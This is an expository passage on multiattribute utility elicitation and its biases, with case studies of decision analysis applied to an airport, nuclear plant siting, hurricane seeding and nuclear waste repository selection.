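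Fischer had expected the students to violate additive independence when risk was involved, but a simple sum explained 98.8 per cent of the variation that the attributes accounted for. He warned against reading too much into this because the jobs were hypothetical and the two experiments had only 15 usable participants. He had also supplied the attributes, so each student's intuition and model were based on the same information. Students listing their own objectives miss about half of them, so intuition and model would probably agree less in a real decision.

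A more basic problem is that these tests treat intuitive judgement as the standard, although decision analysis is supposed to improve on it. Fischer knew of only two experiments with an independent right answer, and in both, judging the parts separately worked slightly better than judging the whole.

A good fit also doesn't show that the theory's conditions hold. *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, a review by von Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), reported correlations between models and whole judgements mostly in the high 0.80s or low 0.90s. In one of the studies, students judged apartments on 14 attributes. The students violated additive independence in direct tests, but the additive model still approximated their judgements fairly well.

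### Two questions, two utility curves

A standard gamble involves a sure outcome, a better outcome, a worse outcome and a probability. The analyst fixes three of these and asks for the fourth. According to expected utility theory, it makes no difference which one the analyst asks for. Most ask for either the probability or the sure outcome, which is called the certainty equivalent.

Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, went back to a survey of 30 published utility curves. The survey had pooled the curves and concluded that people most often seek risk below a target, such as breaking even, and avoid it above. Hershey and colleagues separated the 28 curves that the survey had classified as bending one way or the other by the question used to obtain them:

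| Question | Curves | Risk-seeking below the target | Risk-seeking above the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent | 17 | 16 | 4 |
| Probability | 11 | 2 | 8 |

The two questions gave nearly opposite results, but the curves came from different studies of different people, so the question may not be the only cause. The authors therefore ran their own experiments. The published version, *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982), concluded that certainty-equivalent questions generally produce more risk-seeking answers than probability questions.

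They also demonstrated four other influences that expected utility theory rules out. For the flood council, these would be:

- the particular probability and costs in the gamble;
- whether the gamble involves only costs or mixes costs with gains;
- whether the council would be taking on a risk or paying to get rid of one it already has;
- whether the analyst describes an abstract bet or a levee contract.

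Hershey and Schoemaker made a stricter comparison in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985) by asking each person both kinds of question. Suppose a councillor says that paying 24 million dollars for certain is as bad as an even chance of paying nothing or 40 million. The analyst later asks what chance of paying nothing would make the gamble as bad as paying 24 million for certain. The consistent answer is 0.5. In four experiments, covering gains and losses and both question orders, people's answers were systematically inconsistent. The probability question tended to give higher utilities for the sure outcome, which makes people look more averse to risk.

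Misjudged probabilities alone cannot explain this result, so something else must change between the two questions. A person who treats a 0.5 chance as if it were 0.4 should do so in both and therefore pass the test.

Johnson and Schkade (1989), in *Bias in Utility Assessments*, found that the direction and size of the bias in assessed utilities depended on the gamble's probability and on the difference between its outcomes. Showing people a starting figure could change both the direction and the size. An analyst who starts by asking "Would 0.7 be about right?" may therefore alter the answer.

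Consistent answers over time do not rule out such a bias. *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* describes an experiment on air pollution policies that differed in cost, illness and deaths. People's direct assessments of the outcomes were quite stable over two weeks. But someone who answers 0.7 to the probability question twice, two weeks apart, may still give a certainty equivalent that implies 0.5.

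### The part of prospect theory that matters here

Two ideas from prospect theory explain much of this behavior. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count for more than equal gains. They also overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones.

In a probability question, the sure outcome is fixed and easy to adopt as the reference point. A councillor who starts from "we pay 20 million" sees the gamble as a chance to save 20 million and a risk of losing another 20 million. The loss weighs more than the equal gain, so the councillor demands a high probability of saving. A certainty-equivalent question has no fixed sure outcome, so the councillor is more likely to compare everything with paying nothing. The sure cost then also counts as a loss, which the gamble offers a chance to avoid.

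### Weights and how the analyst lists the attributes

Scaling constants are also sensitive to wording. Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt tested this in 1988 by giving people the same three objectives, described by three to six attributes. In Smith and von Winterfeldt's example, some people weighted "job security" as one attribute in choosing a job, and others weighted its two parts, the stability of the firm and the security of their own position. The two parts together received more weight than the undivided attribute. The total weight should have been the same, because the objective's meaning had not changed.

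In the flood council's simplest case, the weighted sum puts one-third of the weight on cost and two-thirds on flooding. The levee ranks first as long as the weight on cost is between about 0.14 and 0.5. Above that range doing nothing wins, and below it the buyout wins. A modest splitting effect would therefore leave the levee first. But if the analyst divides cost into construction and upkeep, and the council spreads its weight evenly over the three attributes, cost gets two-thirds of the weight. Doing nothing then scores 0.83 and the levee 0.70.

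The range of an attribute causes a more serious problem, because a scaling constant should shrink when the range does. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Weber reported in 1993 that people adjusted their importance judgements too little when the range changed. Gregory Fischer found in 1995 that weights followed the range best when people traded one attribute directly against another, and worst when they rated importance. His own 1972 rating-scale method had asked for importance as a percentage of the most important attribute, without mentioning a range.

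If the flood council drops the buyout, which halves the range of cost, the ranking depends on whether it adjusts its constants:

| Constants after the buyout is dropped (cost, flooding) | Do nothing | Levee |
|---|---|---|
| Fully adjusted: 0.15, 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Not adjusted: 0.30, 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Doing nothing ranks first if the council makes less than about 42 per cent of the required adjustment. Removing an option that nobody would have chosen could therefore reverse the choice between the other two.

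People also give too much weight to proxy attributes. In a 1987 experiment on pollution control by Fischer and colleagues, people traded off the cost of controls against illnesses in one set of questions and against emissions in another, with a mathematical model linking emissions to illness. Smith and von Winterfeldt report that people consistently gave emissions more weight than their own answers about illness implied. The council could make the same mistake if it weighted the height of the river instead of the number of flooded homes.

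Supporters of simple weighting methods argued that such errors hardly matter. Fischer had tested this in 1972 by scoring 1,000 random options on three, five and nine attributes. Weighting the most important attribute 81 times as heavily as the least important gave scores that correlated at about 0.97 with those from a ratio of nine to one. With equal weights, the correlation fell to about 0.75. Errors in the weights are therefore often harmless only when they are small.

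His random options also made the weights look less important than they usually are. He drew each attribute independently, so many options were good or bad on everything. On a real shortlist, the cheap options tend to be worse in other ways, because plans that cost more and protect fewer homes have already been dropped. The choice then depends mostly on the trade-off between cost and protection, which the weights represent.

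### The trade-off method

One response is to ask questions whose answers do not depend on how people weight probabilities. McCord and de Neufville proposed in 1986 having people compare two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure outcome, and the resulting utilities depended less on the probabilities in the gambles. Wakker and Deneffe (1996) removed the effect of the weights altogether in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*.

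To use their *trade-off method* for the council's cost utilities, the analyst describes two plans whose cost depends on a coin toss:

- Plan A costs nothing on heads and 50 million dollars on tails.
- Plan B costs x on heads and 44 million on tails.

The council says that the plans are equally good if x is 13 million. The analyst then changes plan A's cost on heads to 13 million and asks for a new x. The council says 24 million. Let a be the weight the council gives to heads and b the weight it gives to tails, whatever those are. The two answers mean that

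a·u(0) + b·u(50) = a·u(13) + b·u(44)

a·u(13) + b·u(50) = a·u(24) + b·u(44).

Rearranging each equation gives

a[u(0) − u(13)] = b[u(44) − u(50)]

a[u(13) − u(24)] = b[u(44) − u(50)].

The right-hand sides are equal, so a cancels and u(0) − u(13) = u(13) − u(24). Going from 0 to 13 million lowers utility as much as going from 13 to 24 million. Two more questions give 33 and 40 million, so the utilities of 0, 13, 24, 33 and 40 million are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. These match the council's earlier certainty equivalents because the imaginary council follows expected utility perfectly.

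The analyst needs to keep the cost on tails above every cost on heads, because in the modern version of prospect theory the weight of an outcome depends on whether it is the better or the worse one in the gamble. If the order changed halfway, a would not cancel.

The method works even if nobody knows the probability. The analyst can replace the coin with "the surgery succeeds", or say that one outcome will "probably" happen, provided the respondent interprets the phrase the same way each time. The drawbacks are that the gambles are more complicated and there are usually a few more questions. Each answer also becomes part of the next question, so an error in the first answer carries through to the rest.

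Wakker and Deneffe tested the trade-off method on length of life with 54 people: 15 doctoral students in economics, 15 psychology undergraduates and 24 medical residents. Participants imagined that they had one of two diseases, without knowing which, and chose between two operations that would give them different numbers of years depending on the disease. The analysis included 41 of the participants. A second experiment used money. Certainty-equivalent and probability questions made people look more averse to risk for years of life than for money, but the trade-off method gave similar utility curves for both. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that the extra caution about life came from departures from expected utility, not from the utility of life.

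Everyone answered the trade-off questions first, because the researchers needed those answers to construct the other questions. Practice or fatigue could therefore have contributed to the difference between methods.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed a formula for correcting people's answers when analysts have only the ordinary questions to work with. They argued that analysts had been using expected utility both to calculate the best choice and to interpret what people say. They kept it for the calculation and used prospect theory for the interpretation.

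Suppose someone answers p to a probability question about a sure outcome. If the sure outcome is the reference point, the gamble offers a gain of 1 − u with probability p and a loss of u with probability 1 − p, where u is the utility the analyst wants. The person is indifferent when

w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u.

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights that people give to the probabilities of gains and losses, and λ is how much more a loss counts than a gain. In 1992, Kahneman and Tversky estimated λ at 2.25. For an answer of 0.6, w⁺ is about 0.47 and w⁻ about 0.39, so u is 0.47 / (0.47 + 2.25 × 0.39), or 0.35. An answer of 0.3 gives a u of 0.19.

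The council gave three such answers: 0.6 for the cost utility of 20 million, 0.3 for the scaling constant of cost and 0.6 for the constant of flooding. Correcting all three changes the ranking:

| | Do nothing | Levee | Buyout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as given | 0.65 | 0.774 | 0.60 |
| Corrected answers | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

In an experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues found that their corrections removed the discrepancy between probability and certainty-equivalent questions. That is good evidence that the corrections describe a group well, but a formula based on averages can be wrong for a particular council. The council can check the corrected figures by comparing two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of the best or the worst on both attributes, and the second gives an even chance of having one attribute at its best and the other at its worst. The corrected expected utilities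 are 0.50 for the first and 0.27 for the second, whereas the original ones were 0.50 and 0.45. If the council finds the two lotteries almost equally good, the correction was too strong for it.

The corrections also depend on prospect theory being right about probabilities. Andreoni and Sprenger asked people to match one gamble with another they considered equally good. Expected utility performed well when no outcome was certain but failed near certainty for about 40 per cent of participants. The data did not fit prospect theory's probability weights and were better explained by a direct preference for certainty. This weakens the case for the formula more than for the trade-off method, which never offers a sure outcome.

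### Consistency checks in the interview

Bleichrodt and colleagues recommended their corrections for cases where the analyst cannot discuss inconsistencies with the respondent, but decision analysts usually can. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer had already advised checking for consistency while building the function. They explained that if an independence condition fails, the constants will depend on which alternatives the analyst used to find them, so getting the same constants from different questions is a useful test.

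The analyst could ask the council for the utility of 24 million dollars both ways. If the answers are 0.5 and 0.65, the analyst shows the council the conflict and explains why the sure outcome may have become a reference point. To check the weights, the analyst can ask for a direct trade-off between dollars and homes and see whether the constants imply the same answer. These checks take little effort. The experiments on bias mostly recorded first answers, so they probably overstate the error that remains after a careful interview.

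Revised answers can agree without being more accurate. A councillor who picks 0.57 just to end the conversation becomes consistent but has no better idea of what the town wants. The analyst should calculate the ranking with both original answers and spend time on the conflict only if it affects the choice. Here it doesn't, because the levee ranks first whenever the utility of a 20 million cost is above 0.28, if the scaling constants are right.

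### Do people want to obey the axioms?

All these repairs assume that people would rather follow expected utility than their first impressions. Savage did when he reconsidered Allais's problem. In the 1960s, Kenneth MacCrimmon interviewed business executives who had violated the axioms and reported that most of them came to regard their choices as mistakes. But the executives might have sensed which answer the interviewer wanted.

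Slovic and Tversky removed some of that pressure in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). Students made choices in Allais's and Ellsberg's problems, and each then read an argument against their own choice. Those who had violated the axiom read a case for it, and those who had obeyed it read a case for violating it. Few changed their minds, and most of the violators kept their original choices even after reading the argument that had persuaded Savage.

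The result shows that a written explanation does not persuade most people, but it does not show why. Some may have rejected the axiom after thinking about it, while others may not have followed the argument or seen any reason to reconsider a choice about a few hypothetical dollars.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked participants which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with money depending on the answer. Participants then chose between lotteries, and the researchers showed them any choice that conflicted with an axiom they had selected. Participants could change the choice, drop the axiom or leave the conflict alone. Large majorities selected the standard axioms, including independence, while few selected the opposite rules that the researchers had included as a check. When people resolved a conflict, they changed the lottery choice more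 often than they dropped the axiom.

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, a 2020 working paper by Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball, used a similar approach with a more realistic decision. They asked 596 students at Cornell University to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They then broke the axioms into simple steps, showed the students where their choices conflicted and let them reconsider. On average, the revised choices came closer to satisfying almost all of the axioms. The exception involved regret, which can make winning nothing feel worse after turning down a sure prize.

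Slovic and Tversky gave students somebody else's argument against a choice they had just made, whereas the later researchers showed people a conflict between their own answers. A decision analyst who follows the second approach would ask the council whether it accepts independence before showing it any lottery, and return to the question only if a later answer conflicts with the council's first answer. If the councillors see the conflict and keep both answers, the analyst can no longer use independence to overrule them.

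## Published applications

Officials who commission a decision analysis have to supply all the judgements and then decide whether to act on the ranking, whereas laboratory researchers can study one judgement at a time, with little depending on the answer. Four studies from the 1970s and 1980s applied the whole procedure.

### Mexico City's airport

In 1971 Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to advise the president on how to develop the capital's airports for the rest of the century. The existing airport, at Texcoco, was about five miles from the city centre. The main alternative was farmland at Zumpango, 25 miles to the north. Keeney worked on the analysis with the ministry, Raiffa and Richard de Neufville of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

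Each alternative specified which of four kinds of traffic (international, domestic, general and military) would use which site in 1975, 1985 and 1995. That allows 16 arrangements for each year and 4,096 plans in all. Ministry officials supplied the probabilities, and the Director of Airports answered the utility questions. Keeney and Raiffa later published his scaling constants in their book:

| Attribute | Measure | Scaling constant |
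|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Aircraft movements per hour | 0.60 |
| Cost | Millions of pesos | 0.48 |
| Safety | People killed or badly hurt per accident | 0.35 |
| Social disruption | People displaced | 0.18 |
| Noise | People exposed to high noise levels | 0.18 |
| Access | Travel time to the airport | 0.10 |

The constants add up to 1.89, so the utility function is multiplicative with a negative k, about −0.88. A plan with the best capacity and cost but the worst level on the other four attributes has a utility of 0.60 + 0.48 − 0.88 × 0.60 × 0.48, or about 0.83. The function implies that the director is indifferent between that plan and a gamble with an 83 per cent chance of the best airport on all six attributes and a 17 per cent chance of the worst, which few people would guess from the six constants.

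This first model ranked arrangements for the next 25 years, but the ministry needed to know what to do in 1971. The team therefore built a second model of the government's options that year, which included political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change course later. The ministry had favoured a quick move to Zumpango but ended up recommending development in stages. Keeney wrote that the work had a major effect on the ministry's advice, but that its influence on the final decision was unclear. The old airport remained the city's main one, and a second civilian airport opened near Zumpango only in 2022.

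### Nuclear plant sites in the Pacific Northwest

In 1974 the Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency owned by 21 public utilities, asked Woodward-Clyde to find sites for a large nuclear plant it might need after 1984. *Evaluating Potential Nuclear Power Plant Sites in the Pacific Northwest* (Keeney and Nair, 1976) describes the study, and Bell and colleagues printed an account of it with a discussion among specialists.

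The search area covered 170,000 square miles. The team mapped the places that met minimum requirements, such as being more than three miles from any town of over 2,500 people and less than ten miles from a water supply. Engineers, geologists and environmental scientists then visited these areas and picked nine sites. The team admitted that a strict cut-off can eliminate a site that narrowly fails one requirement and does very well on the rest, but thought the time saved was worth the risk.

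The analysts began with about 30 possible objectives and dropped those that could hardly affect the ranking. Lost fishing revenue, for example, would be at most 500,000 dollars a year, while the plant would cost 200 to 300 million a year. Six attributes remained:

| Attribute | Worst level | Scaling constant |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost above that of the cheapest site | 40 million dollars | 0.400 |
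| Population index | 0.20 | 0.358 |
| Salmon lost | All the fish in a stream of 100,000 | 0.218 |
| Disruption to nearby towns | 7 on a scale from 0 to 7 | 0.104 |
| Power line through sensitive land | 50 miles | 0.059 |
| Biological damage at the site | 8 on a scale from 0 to 8 | 0.013 |

The population index weights each person by the inverse square of their distance from the reactor, so one person a mile away counts as much as a hundred people ten miles away. This makes it a better proxy for radiation risk than Gros's count of everyone within fifteen miles.

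Specialists in each subject supplied the probabilities. They treated the population index and the length of the power line as known. For cost they used a bell curve with a standard deviation of a quarter of the average. They had little evidence for that figure, so they also tried a half.

Woodward-Clyde's staff answered the preference questions, trying to take the client's point of view. They judged a site that cost an extra 40 million dollars a year and had nobody living nearby to be as good as one that cost an extra 5 million and had the worst population index, so they were willing to spend 35 million a year to avoid that exposure. The constants add up to 1.15, so the function is again multiplicative with a negative k.

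The largest uncertainty was the soil at three of the sites. It might turn liquid in an earthquake, in which case the builders would have to dig it out and replace it. The team calculated expected utilities for both cases:

| Site | Soil is sound | Soil needs replacing at S2, S3 and S4 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| S2 | 0.920 | 0.887 |
| S3 | 0.921 | 0.822 |
| S4 | 0.868 | 0.827 |
| S5 | 0.843 | 0.843 |
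| S7 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| S6, S8 and S9 | about 0.81 | about 0.81 |

In the sensitivity analysis, S3 dropped from first place to sixth if its soil was bad. Other changes, such as raising all the extra costs by half, hardly affected the order of the best six. The client therefore learned that the soil at S3 was the next question to study.

The team recommended detailed studies of S1, S2 and S7. If soil tests cleared S3 and S4, it recommended S2, S3 and S4 instead, although S1 scored higher than S4. According to the account, S1, S2 and S3 are close together, and the team presumably did not want to study three neighbouring sites. A ranking of single sites cannot include a preference about combinations of sites.

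In the discussion, the British operational researcher Patrick Rivett objected to using experts' preferences in place of the public's. He recalled disputes over factories in beautiful places, where the middle class protested loudly and the people who would have got the jobs were silent. Ward Edwards, a psychologist, thought that experts could judge how bad it is to lose a given number of salmon, but that weighing salmon against wilderness was a question for the public. Keeney agreed in theory, but said that in practice a small group makes such decisions anyway, and that an explicit analysis at least lets other people see its assumptions.

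All nine alternatives were sites for a new plant. The client, the Supply System, had not asked whether it would need another plant, and that question turned out to matter more than the choice of site. The Supply System built nothing on any of the nine sites, finished only one of the five reactors it had started elsewhere, and defaulted on 2.25 billion dollars of bonds in 1983.

### Seeding hurricanes

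"The Decision to Seed Hurricanes", by Howard, Matheson and North (*Science*, 1972), analysed whether the American government should seed a hurricane heading for the coast. In the 1960s government scientists tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them, which meant dropping silver iodide into the clouds near the eye. They seeded Hurricane Debbie on two days in August 1969, and its peak winds fell by 31 per cent on one day and 15 per cent on the other. Policy still restricted seeding to experiments on storms far from land.

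They followed Howard's method and put a single value, in dollars, on each outcome. The uncertain quantity was the change in the storm's strongest winds in the last twelve hours before landfall. Records of past storms indicated that damage rises with roughly the 4.4th power of wind speed, so a wind 16 per cent stronger does almost twice the damage. From the Debbie results and meteorologists' opinions, the analysts put the probability that seeding weakens storms on average at 0.49, that it has no effect at 0.49, and that it strengthens them at 0.02. Since winds also change without seeding, both alternatives are lotteries:

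| Change in wind | Probability if seeded | Probability if not seeded | Property damage (million dollars) | Responsibility cost if seeded (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +32% | 0.038 | 0.054 | 335.8 | 167.9 |
| +16% | 0.143 | 0.206 | 191.1 | 57.3 |
| None | 0.392 | 0.480 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| −16% | 0.255 | 0.206 | 46.7 | 0 |
| −34% | 0.172 | 0.054 | 16.3 | 0 |

If only property damage counts, seeding reduces the average loss from $116 million to about $94 million, including $250,000 for the seeding. It also lowers the chance of exceeding each level of damage in the table, so if that small cost is ignored, the choice does not depend on the government's attitude to risk.

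If a seeded storm gets stronger, its victims may blame the government, even though the storm might have strengthened anyway. Howard and his colleagues treated this blame as an extra "responsibility cost", equal to 50 per cent of the property damage if the wind rose by 32 per cent, 30 per cent if it rose by 16 per cent, and 5 per cent if it did not change. This raises the average loss from seeding to 111 million dollars, still less than the 116 million expected without seeding. A responsibility cost about a third larger would reverse the ranking.

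Once responsibility is counted, the government's attitude to risk also matters, because seeding now has a 3.8 per cent chance of a loss of about 504 million dollars, while an unseeded storm costs at most 336 million. If the government's risk aversion r is 0.002 per million dollars, a tenth of the flood council's figure, the certainty equivalents are losses of about 124 million for seeding and 122 million for leaving the storm alone. Most economists would expect a national government to be less cautious than that about such sums, but an official who might have to resign over a seeded disaster could well be more cautious.

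The analysts recommended allowing seeding in emergencies and continuing the experiments. The government never seeded a storm that threatened land. Its researchers seeded their last hurricane in 1971 and closed the project in 1983, after finding that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for seeding to work and that unseeded storms go through changes like Debbie's. Seeding therefore probably had no effect. If so, any threatening storm the government seeded would have followed the "not seeded" probabilities, and by the analysts' figures it would have borne an average of 23 million dollars in blame per storm for damage it did not cause.

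### Five sites for nuclear waste

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the US Secretary of Energy to nominate at least five sites for an underground repository and to recommend three of them to the president for *characterization*, which meant digging shafts at each site and studying the rock. The Department of Energy expected this to cost more than 500 million dollars per site. Merkhofer and Keeney (1987) put the cost at up to a billion dollars per site in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites for the Disposal of Nuclear Waste*.

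In 1984 the Department of Energy published a draft ranking of possible repository sites based on three simple methods. Reviewers objected that two of them had no firm theoretical basis and that the department had not applied the third properly. The department's *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985) replaced these methods with a full multiattribute analysis, in which technical experts were to supply the facts and policymakers the values.

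The Department of Energy (1986) published the results in May 1986. Two attributes measured radioactive releases after the repository closed, one over the first 10,000 years and the other up to 100,000 years. Fourteen more covered deaths among workers and the public, damage to the environment and local communities, and cost before closure. Six panels of specialists estimated how each site would perform and how likely events such as a fault movement were. Four senior managers in the department's waste office answered the questions about preferences and trade-offs. Neither group saw the other's answers, so neither could adjust its own to help a favourite site.

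The managers' answers met the conditions for an additive function. They valued avoiding one worker's death at 1 million dollars and one death among the public at 4 million. With such trade-offs the analysts could express everything that happens before closure as an equivalent cost in millions of dollars:

| Site | Rock | Cost | Everything else | Total | Rank | Rank without cost | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
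| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Tuff | 8,900 | 154 | 9,054 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | Salt | 9,970 | 203 | 10,173 | 2 | 4 | No |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | Salt | 10,620 | 193 | 10,813 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | Salt | 11,640 | 300 | 11,940 | 4 | 5 | No |
| Hanford, Washington | Basalt | 14,350 | 142 | 14,492 | 5 | 1 | Yes |

The sites barely differed in safety after closure, since the panels expected all five to release far less than the legal limit. On a scale where 100 means no release and 0 means just meeting the limit, the expected utilities ran from 99.76 to 99.99. Including them in the total changed the ranking only if the period after closure received more than 99 per cent of the weight. A weight that high would mean accepting more than 350 cancer deaths before closure to prevent one afterwards. Multiplying the value of a life by 25 did not change the ranking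 either.

The department nevertheless chose the sites ranked first, third and fifth. Its *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) gives the reasons. Preliminary cost estimates had determined the ranking, although cost was among the least important considerations in the siting guidelines. The department was also choosing three sites to study rather than one to build on, and the Act called for different kinds of rock where practicable.

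The argument for studying different rock types is strong, because if salt or tuff turned out to have an unexpected defect, the country would still have another option. Three of the five sites were in salt, so studying three kinds of rock required including both Yucca Mountain and Hanford.

The argument about cost is much weaker, because it separates importance from the size of the differences. Apart from cost, Hanford was better than Richton Dome by the equivalent of 61 million dollars, but it cost about 4.4 billion dollars more. For Hanford to come out ahead, the cost gap would have had to shrink to about 1.4 per cent of its estimated size. The department pointed out that discounting distant costs would narrow the gap, but probably not by that much.

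The variety of rock also does not explain why the department chose Deaf Smith over Richton Dome, since both are salt. Richton Dome was 650 million dollars cheaper, and Deaf Smith was better on everything else by the equivalent of 10 million. The department called the overall preference for Richton "slight" and noted that Deaf Smith was more consistently among the top three when the department tried different combinations of attributes. But counting combinations gives a trivial difference on one attribute as much influence as a very large difference on another.

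The department's 1985 plan had already stated that the method would not decide the matter alone, which was a good answer to the charge that the department had invented excuses after seeing the result. The National Academy of Sciences board that reviewed the analysis also wanted the method to clarify the decision "rather than to make the decision itself".

The dispute grew worse because the Secretary of Energy dropped the search for a second repository on 28 May 1986, the same day he announced the three sites. *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (The Radioactive Exchange, 1986) warned in its headline that this endangered the whole programme. Most of the possible sites for a second repository were in the East, so the western states concluded that they had been left with all the waste for political reasons. Nevada, Texas and Washington went to court, and members of Congress accused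 the department of discarding its own ranking.

The analysts had explained that they were comparing single sites, and that judging sets of three would take a harder *portfolio analysis*. This requires estimating how likely each site is to fail, and what it would be worth to have studied another one if it does. The department never did a portfolio analysis, but Keeney did one himself in 1987 and concluded that studying sites one after another would be better than studying three at once.

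In December 1987 Congress ended the work at Hanford and Deaf Smith and ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain, which had ranked first. The department applied for a licence there in 2008 and moved to withdraw the application in 2010, after years of opposition from Nevada.

### One decision maker or many

Four managers answered the questions about the nuclear waste repository on behalf of a country whose people had conflicting interests. Electricity customers would pay for the repository through a fee on nuclear power, while people near it would live with the construction boom and the damage to the landscape. By the managers' trade-offs, the harm to people near the site was equivalent to 26 million dollars at Hanford and 142 million at Richton Dome, but Hanford would have cost customers billions more. Residents of Washington State, where Hanford is, were instead comparing a repository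 near them with one somewhere else.

Keeney proposed making such conflicts explicit. The analyst first assesses a utility function for each affected group, u₁ to u_J. The decision maker then assesses an overall utility function, u(u₁, u₂, …, u_J), which specifies how much loss to one group is acceptable for a given gain to another.

Suppose the riverside residents in the flood example care only about flooding and the hill residents only about cost. The council's formula is then a utility function over the two groups, with the larger scaling constant for the riverside. If the council swapped the two constants, doing nothing would score 0.80 and the levee 0.68, so choosing the constants amounts to choosing between the two neighbourhoods.

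The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that there is no satisfactory way to derive a group's preferences from its members' rankings. If there are at least three alternatives, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- it produces a consistent ranking whatever the members' rankings are;
- if everyone prefers A to B, the group does too;
- the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how the members rank A and B;
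- no single member always gets their way.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose one councillor ranks the levee first, then doing nothing, then the buyout. Another ranks doing nothing first, then the buyout, then the levee. A third ranks the buyout first, then the levee, then doing nothing. The levee beats doing nothing, doing nothing beats the buyout, and the buyout beats the levee, each by two votes to one, so the council has no utility function for an analyst to assess.

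The usual reply is that Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, while decision analysts also ask how strong preferences are. A standard gamble distinguishes a councillor who finds the levee almost as good as the best option from one who finds it almost as bad as the worst. John Harsanyi had shown in 1955 what follows if the council and both groups obey the axioms of expected utility, and if the council is indifferent between two lotteries whenever both groups are. Let W(a, b) be the council's utility when the riverside's utility is a and the hill's is b, with W(0, 0) = 0. Compare two coin tosses:

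- heads gives (a, b) and tails gives (0, 0);
- heads gives (a, 0) and tails gives (0, b).

Each group has the same expected utility in both, so the council must be indifferent. Therefore W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). The same reasoning shows that W(a, 0) is proportional to a and W(0, b) to b, so the council's utility must be a weighted sum of the groups' utilities.

In 1976 Keeney reached the same weighted sum from conditions modelled on Arrow's, but with utilities in place of rankings. The economist Amartya Sen showed that using utilities does not avoid Arrow's problem if nobody can compare one person's utilities with another's. Harsanyi and Keeney avoid the problem only because somebody, either the decision maker or the group by agreement, judges how much a gain to the hill is worth compared with a gain to the riverside, and whether anyone is entitled to make that judgement is a political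 question.

Standard gambles may also be a poor measure of strength of preference. Two residents may feel equally strongly about the levee, but the one who hates gambling will give it a higher utility, and the weighted sum would count that caution as stronger preference. The Department of Energy's analysts relied on an extra judgement, checking that the managers' utility function also measured how much better one consequence was than another. People who know their answers will be summed with other people's also have a reason to exaggerate them.

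The council's formula breaks Harsanyi's rule for the same reason that it failed the test of additive independence. The council prefers a lottery in which both groups share the same fate to one in which either group wins at the other's expense, although each group is indifferent between the two. Harsanyi would call this a mistake. Someone who cares about equality can reply that the council has a reason of its own to dislike an outcome in which half the town wins and half loses. Keeney and Craig Kirkwood allowed for this in 1975 with a multiplicative function of the members' utilities, which does not require the council to be indifferent whenever everyone else is.

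In the waste dispute no single person had the authority to choose the constants, because Congress, the department and the states could each obstruct the others. For such cases Keeney suggested a more modest use of the groups' utility functions, in which the analyst compares them to see where the parties agree and looks for a new alternative that all of them would prefer. Gros had already tried this with four groups in a study of New England.

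### What a case report can and cannot show

The four studies show that busy officials and specialists can carry out the steps. The Director of Airports and the four waste managers all answered lottery and trade-off questions, and the analysts used the answers to produce rankings that other people could check.

These applications also show a weakness in step one, because analysts often modeled a simpler question than the one officials faced. The first airport model compared traffic patterns up to 1995, although the ministry had to choose its next step. The power plant study compared sites, but the utility's most serious problem was whether to build at all. The waste study scored sites one by one, while the law required a set of three. The analysts noticed the gap themselves in the airport and waste cases, but only the airport team addressed it before the ministry gave its advice.

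A case report cannot show that the analysis led to a better choice, because nobody sees how the rejected alternative would have turned out, and even a good result may be luck. The reports also come from people with an interest in the method. Keeney worked on the airport, power plant and waste studies and helped write them up, and he himself judged that the airport analysis had influenced the ministry. Analysts have less reason to publish a study that a client ignored. The waste case is an exception because the law required the department to publish its reasons, so outsiders could see that it had departed from the ranking.

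The hurricane study comes closest to a test, because meteorologists later learned that seeding probably has no effect. The analysts had given that possibility a probability of 0.49. One result cannot show whether the analysts were well calibrated, and it does not make their advice wrong, because they could not have known it in 1972.

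## Trials and surveys of decision analysis in use

Published cases of decision analysis include no comparison with people who decided without it. When many people face the same kind of choice, researchers can pick at random who uses decision analysis and compare the groups. In the early 2000s, British researchers set up three such medical trials, and in each they planned to ask patients for their own utilities.

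### High blood pressure

Drugs for high blood pressure reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but patients who feel well usually have to take them for life and may get side effects. Montgomery, Fahey and Peters (2003), in *A factorial randomised controlled trial of decision analysis and an information video*, tested two ways of helping patients decide whether to take the drugs. Doctors at 21 general practices in south-west England referred newly diagnosed patients, and the researchers randomly divided 217 of them into four groups. One group had a decision analysis, one received a video and leaflets, one had both and one had only usual care.

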